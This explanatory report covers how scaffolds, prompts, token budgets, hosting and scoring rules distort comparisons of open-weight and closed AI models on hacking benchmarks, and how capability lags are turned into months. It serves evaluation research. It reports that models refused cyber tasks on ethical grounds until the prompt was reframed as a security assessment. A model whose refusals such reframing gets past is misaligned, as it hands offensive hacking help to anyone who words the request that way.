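# Scaffolding and elicitation confounds in comparing open-weight and closed AI models on hacking tasks

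## What a hacking score measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can hack. Given a command line and a goal, a capable model will search software for a flaw, write code to exploit it, and try something else when the code fails. AI companies, governments and universities measure this ability with sets of practice tasks. Many of them want to know how far the models that anyone can download trail those that stay on their developers' servers.

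An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through interfaces its developer controls. This matters for security because the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded copy, and anyone who has one can remove its safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed models before similar abilities become freely available. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates the lag at four to seven months. That estimate is based on test scores, which depend on the software, settings and rules chosen for each test as well as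 on the model.

Many of the tests descend from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which human hackers recover a secret string, the flag, from a system or file that the organisers made vulnerable on purpose. The flag makes grading easy, since a submitted string is either right or wrong. Five kinds of test come up repeatedly in comparisons of models:

- Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, collected 40 professional-level CTF tasks from four competitions. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest and almost 25 hours for the hardest.
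- Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*, assembled 200 challenges from New York University's annual competition, in six categories that include cryptography and web security.
- Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, test whether an agent can reproduce a real vulnerability, since repaired, from a short description and the program's source code. There are 1,507 of these.
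- Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, take 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and record how far up a ladder of 16 capabilities an agent climbs, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own.
- A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must chain many attack steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it.

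None of these is the same as hacking a defended company. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 19 papers on AI-driven attacks and found that in all but two, the agents targeted single machines. All 19 papers reported a success rate. Six also tracked intermediate steps, but without a shared definition of a step.

### One attempt, turn by turn

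One of the easier NYU challenges, worth 50 points on a scale that runs to 500, consists of a text file of numbers and a note from the sender insisting that the file is a QR code. The following attempt at this real challenge is invented.

The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when it stops. It opens with a prompt containing the challenge text, the file name and the available tools. The model replies with a command to print the file. It can't run commands, so the scaffold runs this one on an isolated practice computer and returns the output, a column of large whole numbers. In its second turn, the model tries reading each number in binary as a row of black and white squares, and writes a short Python script to draw the picture. The picture comes out crooked because rows that start with zeros lose them and end up too short. In the third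 turn, the model pads those rows and draws the picture again. In the fourth it runs a QR reader, which prints the flag, and in the fifth it submits the flag. A grading program checks the flag against the stored answer and gives the task a score of 1. In a less lucky run, the model would abandon the idea after the crooked picture, try several unrelated ciphers, and reach its limit on turns or on tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) with a score of 0.

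Zhang and colleagues write this loop as three operations that repeat at every turn $t$:

$$r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t)$$
$$s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$
$$m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

Here $m$ is the memory, meaning the text the model sees; $r$ is the model's response and $a$ the action in it; $s$ is the state of the practice computer and $o$ the output it returns. The model is responsible only for the first line. The scaffold and the test environment handle the other two lines and determine what $m$ contains at the start. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the scaffold (Anthropic calls it the "harness") and the model together.

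### What else goes into the score

Keep the model and the QR puzzle fixed, and the result can still change.

A hacking score depends on the scaffold, the tools and the computer's resources as well as the model. Cybench's standard scaffold keeps only the opening prompt and the last three exchanges, so a model that printed a file earlier than that must print it again to see its contents. Scaffolds also differ in what they do when a model pauses. OpenAI's o4-mini scored poorly on CyberGym, and Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which ended the run early. Lee and Brumley include an optional reminder for this case, telling the model to continue. Missing tools add work, since a model that needs a QR reader must install or write one if the practice computer has none. A tight limit on the computer's memory can also affect the score, because a brief spike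 in use can shut the machine down in the middle of a task. Engineers at Anthropic ran one agent benchmark under six resource configurations to see how much the scores changed.

The prompt can determine whether a model attempts a task. Zhang and colleagues found in early trials that models sometimes refused on ethical grounds, so they added a line to the prompt explaining that the exercise was a security assessment. After that, only two of their eight models ever refused.

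Open-weight and closed models differ almost by definition in their hosting, the machines and software that run the model. Shao and colleagues reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through those companies' interfaces, while the open-weight models ran on servers that any user of the benchmark could set up. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one accepts shorter inputs or stores the parameters at lower precision to save memory. Scores also depend on the model's settings. On a 300-task sample of CyberGym, GPT-5 solved 7.7% of tasks with minimal reasoning effort and 22.0% with high effort.

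A score also depends on how many turns or tokens an agent can use and how many attempts it gets. Cybench's agents had 15 turns per task in 2024, and ExploitBench's had 300 in 2026. AISI caps tokens, at 2.5 million per attempt on its shorter tasks. Evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model with a 20% chance per attempt reaches 67% over five. Extra attempts can close a gap between models. On Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of tasks and GPT-4o 12.5% with one attempt per task, but both solved 17.5% with the best of three.

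A model can also score 1 on the QR challenge without working out the answer, because the challenge dates from 2023 and the benchmark's public files include the flag. The task or its solution may have been in the training data (training contamination), or an agent with web access may find the published answer during the test (solution lookup).

Finally, the scoring rule alone can change which model ranks first. Zhang and colleagues scored the same eight models in three ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most whole tasks without help. GPT-4o led when a series of questions first guided the agent through the intermediate steps. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the largest share of intermediate questions correctly, though it solved only 10% of whole tasks without help.

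### Which way a distortion pushes

With this many choices at each stage, any two evaluation scores are hard to compare, concludes *why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests. A confound is a difference between two test setups that changes the scores and that a reader can mistake for a difference between the models. Many confounds come from unequal elicitation. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance through scaffold, prompt, budget or training. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation helped about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. An evaluator who does this work well for one model and badly for another can create or erase a gap between their scores.

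Careless testing can put the open-weight model at a disadvantage, though it doesn't always. A product such as Claude Code or Codex joins a scaffold to a particular model, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the pair as designed and optimised together. An open-weight model placed in such a scaffold inherits instructions and tool formats tuned for the closed model. If these lower its score, the gap between the two models looks wider than it is.

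But a scaffold can also provide so much help that different models get similar scores. Cybench's guided mode, with its leading questions, comes close to this. Without guidance, and with one attempt per task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B solved 7.5%. With guidance, both solved 15%. There were only 40 tasks, so the counts went from seven and three to six each, and some of that change could easily be chance. Still, help with planning is most useful to a model that plans badly, so it should shrink the gap.

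Sometimes the same intervention has opposite effects. In a secondary experiment, Lee and Brumley added coaching to ExploitBench: reminders to submit partial work, a notice when three quarters of the turns had been used, and the nudge to continue after an early stop. They counted the bugs on which each model built at least one controllable tool for corrupting memory inside the browser engine, a middle rung of the ladder.

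| Model | Without coaching | With coaching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 13 of 41 | 22 of 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 16 of 41 | 8 of 41 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 0 of 41 | 3 of 41 |

Kimi's gap with GPT-5.5 grew from 13 bugs to 19, while its gap with Gemini fell from 16 to 5. Part of Gemini's drop came from connection failures rather than coaching, as these cut its runs short about three times as often. Testing only one of the two closed models would have led to a wrong conclusion about how coaching affects Kimi's gap with the other.

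The measured gap between models also depends on how difficult the test is. On ExploitBench's lowest rung, reaching the faulty code, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview (an Anthropic model that was not public at the time) each succeeded on all 41 bugs, so a benchmark that stopped there would show no gap between them. On the top rung, running the attacker's own code, Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 bugs under the standard setup, while the eight public models, both closed and open-weight, succeeded on none. That rung is too hard to show differences among the public models, which appear only on the rungs in between.

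### Matched and best-effort comparisons

There are two reasonable ways to set up a comparison, and they can disagree about which model is better. Suppose two invented models attempt 100 tasks under two scaffolds, with these numbers solved:

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 62 | 50 |
| Open-weight model | 45 | 66 |

A matched comparison tests all models under one identical setup, but that setup can still favor one model. The closed model wins by 17 tasks with scaffold A, while the open-weight model would win by 16 with scaffold B. A best-effort comparison tests each model under the setup that suits it best, after equal tuning effort, and here the open-weight model wins by 4, 66 to 62. All three results are correct, but they suit different purposes. The matched result for scaffold A is useful to a company that already runs that scaffold and wants to choose a model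 for it. The best-effort result gives a better estimate of what a determined attacker could get out of each model, because attackers choose their own tools.

NAAIMES draws the line in a sensible place. The scoring should always be the same for every model, but how far to standardise prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. (The guidance is mainly about simpler tests than hacking agents, though its network says that much of it carries over.)

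Published evaluations tend to fall between matched and best-effort comparisons. ExploitBench's main results are matched, with the same runner, prompt template, six tools and 300 turns for every model. Lee and Brumley also tried GPT-5.5 inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, where it ran its own code on one bug, which it had not done under the common runner. They did not test any other model in its developer's tool, so this is best effort for one model only. Epoch AI, when it combines benchmarks into a single capability scale, takes each model's highest score across settings and providers. That is near best effort, but the highest score depends partly on how many configurations people tried. AISI gave open-weight and closed models the same limits on attempts and tokens, did no elicitation specific to the open-weight models, and expects that its results slightly understate the open-weight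 models' maximum performance. Whether this makes the measured lag too long depends on how much the closed models would have gained from the same extra work.

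## How the gap is measured and turned into months

A capability lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the open-weight model that matches its score. Four groups estimated it for hacking in 2026, and most of their figures lie between four and seven months. They used different tasks and different methods of converting scores to dates.

### Four estimates

AISI looked for the closed models that performed most like two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It used 70 tasks, each testing one kind of skill, such as reverse engineering or breaking into a web application. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, eight require at least ten years of security experience, and the rest fall in between. Every model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well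 as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February, at every difficulty level. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months.

Finding the closest match takes some judgement. AISI considers V4-Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which is five months older. Clark uses the same results to place it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would allow a lag of up to eight months. The method also makes lags change in jumps. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months apart, so a setup that reduced GLM-5.2's successes just enough to match it with Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6 would lengthen its lag from 4.3 months to nearly seven.

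The open-weight models did worse on the cyber range "The Last Ones", where each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about where Opus 4.5 did. V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on the range is therefore more than seven months, but the headline figure of four to seven months excludes this result. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

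*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), instead combines each model's results on four benchmarks into one ability score. The benchmarks are ExploitBench, Cybench, CVE-Bench and CTF-Archive, a collection of 285 difficult CTF challenges. GLM-5.2, which CAISI ran on its own servers, again scored similarly to Opus 4.6, so the four-month figure doesn't depend on one institute's choice of tasks. The agreement is weaker evidence that the setup didn't affect the result, because both institutes used simple general-purpose scaffolds (CAISI's came with Inspect, evaluation software that AISI publishes). If such a scaffold suits GLM-5.2 badly, both estimates of the lag are too long.

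Epoch AI combines hacking benchmarks into a scale called the Cyber ECI. In June 2026 the scale used about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

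Lyptus Research measured time horizons on 291 tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 50%. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months for open models, and a summary titled *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* identifies the open model as GLM-5.

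| Group | Open-weight model | Tasks | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4.3 |
| AISI | V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | about 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step range | just under 7 |
| AISI | V4-Pro | 32-step range | more than 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | four benchmarks, pooled | about 4 |
| Lyptus Research | GLM-5 | 291 tasks, as time horizons | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | hacking benchmarks, pooled | 6 to 7 |

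### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) ranks the model against others but does not give a lag in months. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models.

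The lag calculated from these results depends on what counts as a match. Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, had already completed it, so if a single completion is enough, Kimi K3 trails them by about three months. It had not caught up with them on the average number of steps completed. It had also not caught up on the top rung of ExploitBench, running the attacker's own code, where it succeeded on none of the 41 bugs while the leading models averaged 20. Step counts are also hard to convert into months because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

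GLM-5.3 followed in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) likens it to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits without help, and *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes it as close behind. That would make the lag in exploit building a little over four months, shorter than Epoch AI's six to seven. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as strong as its predecessor at exploit development, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

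The measured gap depends heavily on the benchmark. In Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 roughly matches Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym (84.5 to 83.8) but is far behind it on ExploitBench (54.4 to 78.0).

A test can also be too hard to give any estimate of the lag. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 later completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

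### From scores to ability

A difference in percentage points has no fixed meaning. A model that goes from 50% to 55% has improved a little, while one that goes from 94% to 99% now fails a sixth as often. CAISI therefore converts scores into abilities with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, where students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions have to come out of the same set of answers. CAISI uses the simplest version. Model $i$ has one ability, $\theta_i$, task $j$ has one difficulty, $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is

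$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, equal $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, and only the difference in ability remains. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds, as in chess ratings:

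$$\text{difference in points} = 400 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{odds of model A}}{\text{odds of model B}}\right)$$

On CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the challenges and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 48.4%. If we assume for simplicity that all the challenges are equally hard, the odds of solving one are 0.393/0.607 = 0.647 for GLM-5.2 and 0.484/0.516 = 0.938 for Opus 4.8. The ratio of these odds is 1.45, and 400 times its base-10 logarithm is about 64 points.

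That figure is uncertain even if the setup was perfect. CAISI gives each percentage a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which translates to roughly 30 points on the gap if the two errors are independent. Assuming that all challenges are equally difficult also makes the gap look too small. If both models always solve 30% of the challenges and never solve another 40%, all of the difference comes from the remaining 30%. GLM-5.2 must then have solved 31% of those and Opus 4.8 61%, a gap of about 219 points. CAISI's full calculation avoids this problem by estimating a separate difficulty for every task.

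The same rough conversion, applied to CAISI's other scores, gives GLM-5.2's distance from three closed models:

| Closed model | Lead over GLM-5.2 on CTF-Archive | Lead on ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 64 points (48.4% to 39.3%) | 142 points (38.1% to 21.4%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 227 points (70.5% to 39.3%) | 161 points (40.7% to 21.4%) |
| Mythos Preview | 188 points (65.6% to 39.3%) | 276 points (57.2% to 21.4%) |

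ExploitBench scores are shares of capabilities reached rather than of tasks solved, so its column is the rougher of the two. GPT-5.5 beats Mythos Preview at CTF challenges but loses to it at building exploits. A statistical model with a single ability parameter for each AI can't represent this reversal. Its estimate is a compromise that depends on which benchmarks are included and how many tasks each one has.

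### From ability to months

The simplest way to express the gap in months is to find when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does this for many benchmarks, most of them outside hacking. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several score thresholds when it was released on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones on January 20, 2025, so each threshold counts as a lag of 4.3 months.

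This works only if someone tested the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each threshold. Missing the closed model makes the lag come out too short, and missing the open-weight one makes it too long. Closed models have also passed some thresholds that no open-weight model has reached. These have no measurable lag yet, although some may end up with the longest. AISI's July estimate has a similar limit, since neither of the open-weight models it covers had matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict whether later open-weight models will.

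The other approach is to fit a line through the best closed models over time and divide the gap in points by the line's slope. CAISI fits such a line, though it reports a similar closed model rather than a number of months. The two approaches can give very different results. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and closed models at 8 points on its scale for general capability, or four months. Epoch AI later estimated that the best closed models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take almost seven months. Epoch AI also compares the 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

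A large gap in points doesn't always mean a long lag in months, probably because the frontier moves in jumps. The gap in points is the difference in score between the open-weight model and the newest closed model, while the lag is the time since closed models were last at the open-weight model's level. Just after a big jump, the gap can be large while the lag is still short.

The measured lag also depends on which release date and model version are used. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 but held back the parameters for two weeks. Counting from when the parameters became available to download adds half a month to the model's lag. On the closed side, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a later version of Mythos Preview that outperformed the one AISI first tested,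 so one model name can refer to two levels of ability.

### What a setup error costs in months

Time horizons let researchers express the effect of a flaw in the setup in months. AISI assigns each narrow task the time a human expert would need, measured for over a third of the tasks and estimated for the rest. It then calculates each model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) found a similar doubling time of about five months across five benchmarks.

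If horizons double every $D$ months, a closed model with horizon $H_c$ leads an open-weight model with horizon $H_o$ by

$$\text{lag} = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{H_c}{H_o}\right)$$

If a clumsy scaffold or a bad setting shortens the open-weight model's measured horizon but not the closed model's, the measured lag grows. For a given doubling time, the extra lag depends only on the fraction of the horizon lost. The table shows it for the doubling time of 4.7 months and for the 8 months that AISI had estimated in November 2025.

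| Loss of measured horizon | Added lag if $D$ = 4.7 | Added lag if $D$ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 months | 1.2 months |
| 25% | 2.0 months | 3.3 months |
| 50% | 4.7 months | 8.0 months |
| 75% | 9.4 months | 16.0 months |

A setup that halves the open-weight model's horizon therefore adds 4.7 months of apparent lag, slightly more than the 4.3 months that separate GLM-5.2 from Opus 4.6. In the Lyptus estimate, the lag and the doubling time since 2024 are both 5.7 months, so GLM-5's horizon was about half that of the best closed models. A setup that halved GLM-5's horizon would account for the entire lag. If the setup instead halved the closed model's horizon, it would hide a real gap of the same size.

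Changes of this size do occur. The Decoder reports that Lyptus raised one closed model's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours by giving it a larger token budget. At Lyptus's rate of horizon growth, that increase equals ten months of progress.

By the same formula, the lag in months can shrink without open-weight models catching up, if the doubling time also shrinks. AISI reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But its estimate of the doubling time also fell, from 8 months to 4.7. With a doubling time of 8 months, a lag of six to ten months means that the closed model's horizon is 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the open-weight model's. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means it is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Open-weight models may therefore have stayed the same relative distance behind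 while the frontier moved faster. This is only a rough check, since AISI got its lags by matching models rather than from horizons, and both doubling times are uncertain.

The conversion is less reliable for the newest models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the 4.7-month trend, and if frontier progress has permanently sped up, a halved horizon now corresponds to a gap of fewer months. AISI also has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite can barely measure its horizon.

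### What pooling can and cannot correct

Pooling many benchmarks, as CAISI and Epoch AI do, accounts for some benchmarks being harder than others and makes it possible to compare models that were tested on different ones. For example, CAISI could estimate a CTF-Archive score of 32% for V4-Pro from a subset of the challenges. Pooling also averages out accidents, such as an unlucky run or a tool that breaks on one benchmark.

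Such accidents can be large. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the UK AISI and CAISI report on Kimi K3, a difference of about 26 points on CAISI's scale. Chance may explain part of it. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall ability relies on ExploitBench alone, so an accident there would directly affect it, and the two institutes therefore give the model a wider margin of error.

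Averaging doesn't help when the same flaw lowers all of one model's scores. Suppose that the scaffold expects tool calls in a format that the open-weight model handles badly, and that this takes the same amount $b$ off its effective ability on every task. Its chance of success becomes

$$p_j = \sigma\big((\theta - b) - \delta_j\big)$$

The scores now depend only on the difference $\theta - b$, so the calculation returns that difference as the model's ability. Adding more tasks of the same kind will never separate $\theta$ from $b$ and only shrinks the margin of error around the wrong value. Suppose ten benchmarks each have an independent error that typically shifts the score by 60 points in either direction, and all ten share a handicap of 60 points. Pooling them reduces the independent errors to about 19 points (60 divided by the square root of ten), but the handicap stays at 60.

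A flaw in the evaluation setup distorts the gap only if it affects one side more than the other, because a flaw that lowers every model's measured ability equally cancels when one ability is subtracted from another. To find a distorting flaw, an evaluator has to change the setup and rerun the same model, since adding benchmarks under the old setup leaves the flaw in place.

The choice of benchmarks can also introduce a shared bias. The LessWrong post compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose tasks outsiders can't see. The trend over time was much the same in both, but *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Pooling more public benchmarks would make the understated gap look more certain.

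## How the scaffold changes the gap

To measure how a change of scaffold affects the gap between a closed model and an open-weight one, an evaluator needs four scores: both models in both scaffolds. If $S(m, c)$ is the score of model $m$ in scaffold $c$, moving from scaffold A to scaffold B widens the closed model's lead by

$$\big[S(\text{closed}, B) - S(\text{closed}, A)\big] - \big[S(\text{open}, B) - S(\text{open}, A)\big]$$

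A negative result means the lead shrinks. Some published comparisons of hacking scaffolds lack one of the four scores, and others include no open-weight models.

### What a scaffold supplies

A scaffold's tools can help only the models that use them. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, offered models a tool for looking up which functions in a program call which others. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used it on all 70 batches of files it reviewed over two runs. The open-weight GLM-5.1 used it on 55 of 70, mostly to request broad summaries. Google's small open-weight Gemma-4-31B used it on only 6 of 64, and some of its calls were malformed. Frequent use did not guarantee a benefit, since GPT-5.5 found no more vulnerabilities with the tool than without it.

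The operating system and tools an agent is given also affect its score. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (2026) tested ten models from seven providers on the whole of NYU CTF Bench. It included a factorial study, which varies several parts of the setup in combination to separate their effects. Agents solved 9.5 percentage points more in Kali Linux, a version for security testers that came with more than 100 security tools installed, than in Ubuntu, a general-purpose version. That gain is larger than the difference between the two best models, Claude Opus 4.5 (59%) and Gemini 3 Pro (52%). A machine with few tools probably widens the gap between strong and weak models, because a strong model can write a missing tool itself, but a single overall figure isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

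Memory matters in long tasks, where the record of commands and outputs grows beyond what a model can use reliably. Good notes should help most when a model easily loses track. Splitting the work among several agents also gives each less to track, but every handover takes effort and can lose information. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) attributes the good results of single-agent designs on easy CTF challenges to one agent keeping the whole history and needing no handovers. In the NYU study, assigning planning and execution to models of different strength brought no meaningful benefit, and teams built from a single model did better.

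Scaffolds can also supply knowledge about hacking, but the evidence that this helps is weak. In the NYU study, automatic prompting (software that writes the task prompt) and tips for each category of challenge often lowered scores on machines that were already well equipped. Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, reanalysed 180 CTF runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 received between 591 and 36,001 tokens of instructions. The success rate rose from 77.8% with the shortest instructions to 86.7% with the longest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a task that required inferring a secret from how long operations took, the longest instructions led the agent to an unsuitable technique. Chacko and colleagues suspect that quick, precise feedback from the tools made written advice redundant, although they note that a model already succeeding 78% of the time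 has little room to improve. Another possible reason is that models already know most of what the tips contain. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes that they know a good deal about CTF techniques but have trouble applying them.

Finally, many scaffolds check results before reporting them, and the same check can discard more real vulnerabilities from one model's results than from another's. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model review its own findings and discard the doubtful ones. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, and a later review classed 680 of these as real vulnerabilities. Many of the 680 were duplicates of findings that the model had kept, but some were vulnerabilities that then went unreported. Models differed substantially in how strictly they judged their own findings.

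### One bug in two scaffolds

*Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (Provos, 2026) describes IronCurtain, an open-source scaffold that combines several of these parts to search for unknown vulnerabilities. A coordinating agent reads a journal of the investigation, but never the target's code, and decides which specialised agent should work next. Each specialised agent starts with an empty memory and catches up from the journal and other saved files. The scaffold also requires agents to test suspected flaws by running code, because reading alone produces many false alarms. Using GLM-5.1, IronCurtain found an eighteen-year-old flaw in a widely used software library.

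*How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* (Iozzo, 2026) tests how much of the gap between open-weight models and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 comes from the scaffold. Iozzo gave six models four variants of one known bug. Two were compiled programs, which are harder to analyse because they consist of machine instructions instead of readable source code. In Claude Code, only Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 found the bug in the two compiled versions. With a revised version of the IronCurtain scaffold and ten runs per test, every model except DeepSeek found it in both. Iozzo concludes that a good scaffold closes most of the gap.

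The experiment shows that three of the models could find the bug in compiled code, although a test that used only Claude Code would have suggested that they couldn't. The more general conclusion is less certain.

All four variants contain the same bug, so they count as one sample of what the models can find. If the open-weight models happen to be good at finding this bug, all four results will favor them.

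Opus 4.7 also had no room to improve, because it had already found the bug in both compiled versions using Claude Code. On this measure, a better scaffold could only narrow its lead or leave it unchanged. A test with a harder bug that Opus 4.7 misses in Claude Code might show that IronCurtain helps Opus as much as it helps the other models.

The guidance in the revised scaffold is a bigger problem because it described the type of flaw. This made the search much narrower, though it didn't give away the answer, and someone looking for unknown bugs wouldn't have that information. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the hint from that of IronCurtain's journal and specialised agents. Giving the same hint to the models in Claude Code would help to separate the two effects, as would running IronCurtain with guidance about a different type of flaw.

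Ten runs also give a weak model many chances. A model with a 20% chance of finding the bug in each run has an 89% chance of finding it at least once in ten. A stronger model might find it in every run, but a list of which models ever found the bug would show the two as equal.

GLM-5.1 succeeded in Claude Code, whereas GLM-5, which has the same base model, needed IronCurtain. This suggests that on this bug, additional training helped as much as a better scaffold.

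### Which models gain most

Galea Curmi and Wilde collected all four scores, using a task closer to real work. Four models searched about 150 files of a program in real use for vulnerabilities that were not yet public. The minimal prompt was only a request for security vulnerabilities. The detailed prompt contained an instruction to think like an attacker, a list of about 27 categories of flaw and an explanation of how to avoid false alarms. A third version combined the detailed prompt with a map of the program's function calls and the routes an attacker's input could take. The table gives the number of confirmed vulnerabilities, averaged over two runs.

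| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 (closed) | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B (open-weight) | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.1 | 49.5 | 15.0 | 38.0 |

The detailed prompt cut GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.1 by 70%, and adding the map restored most of it. Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise that the version with the map helped weaker models more. Compared with the minimal prompt, it raised Gemma's count by 96%, GLM-5.1's by 38% and Composer's by 20%, and left GPT-5.5's unchanged. But the detailed prompt alone helped GLM-5.1 more than the much weaker Gemma, raising their counts by 134% and 62% respectively.

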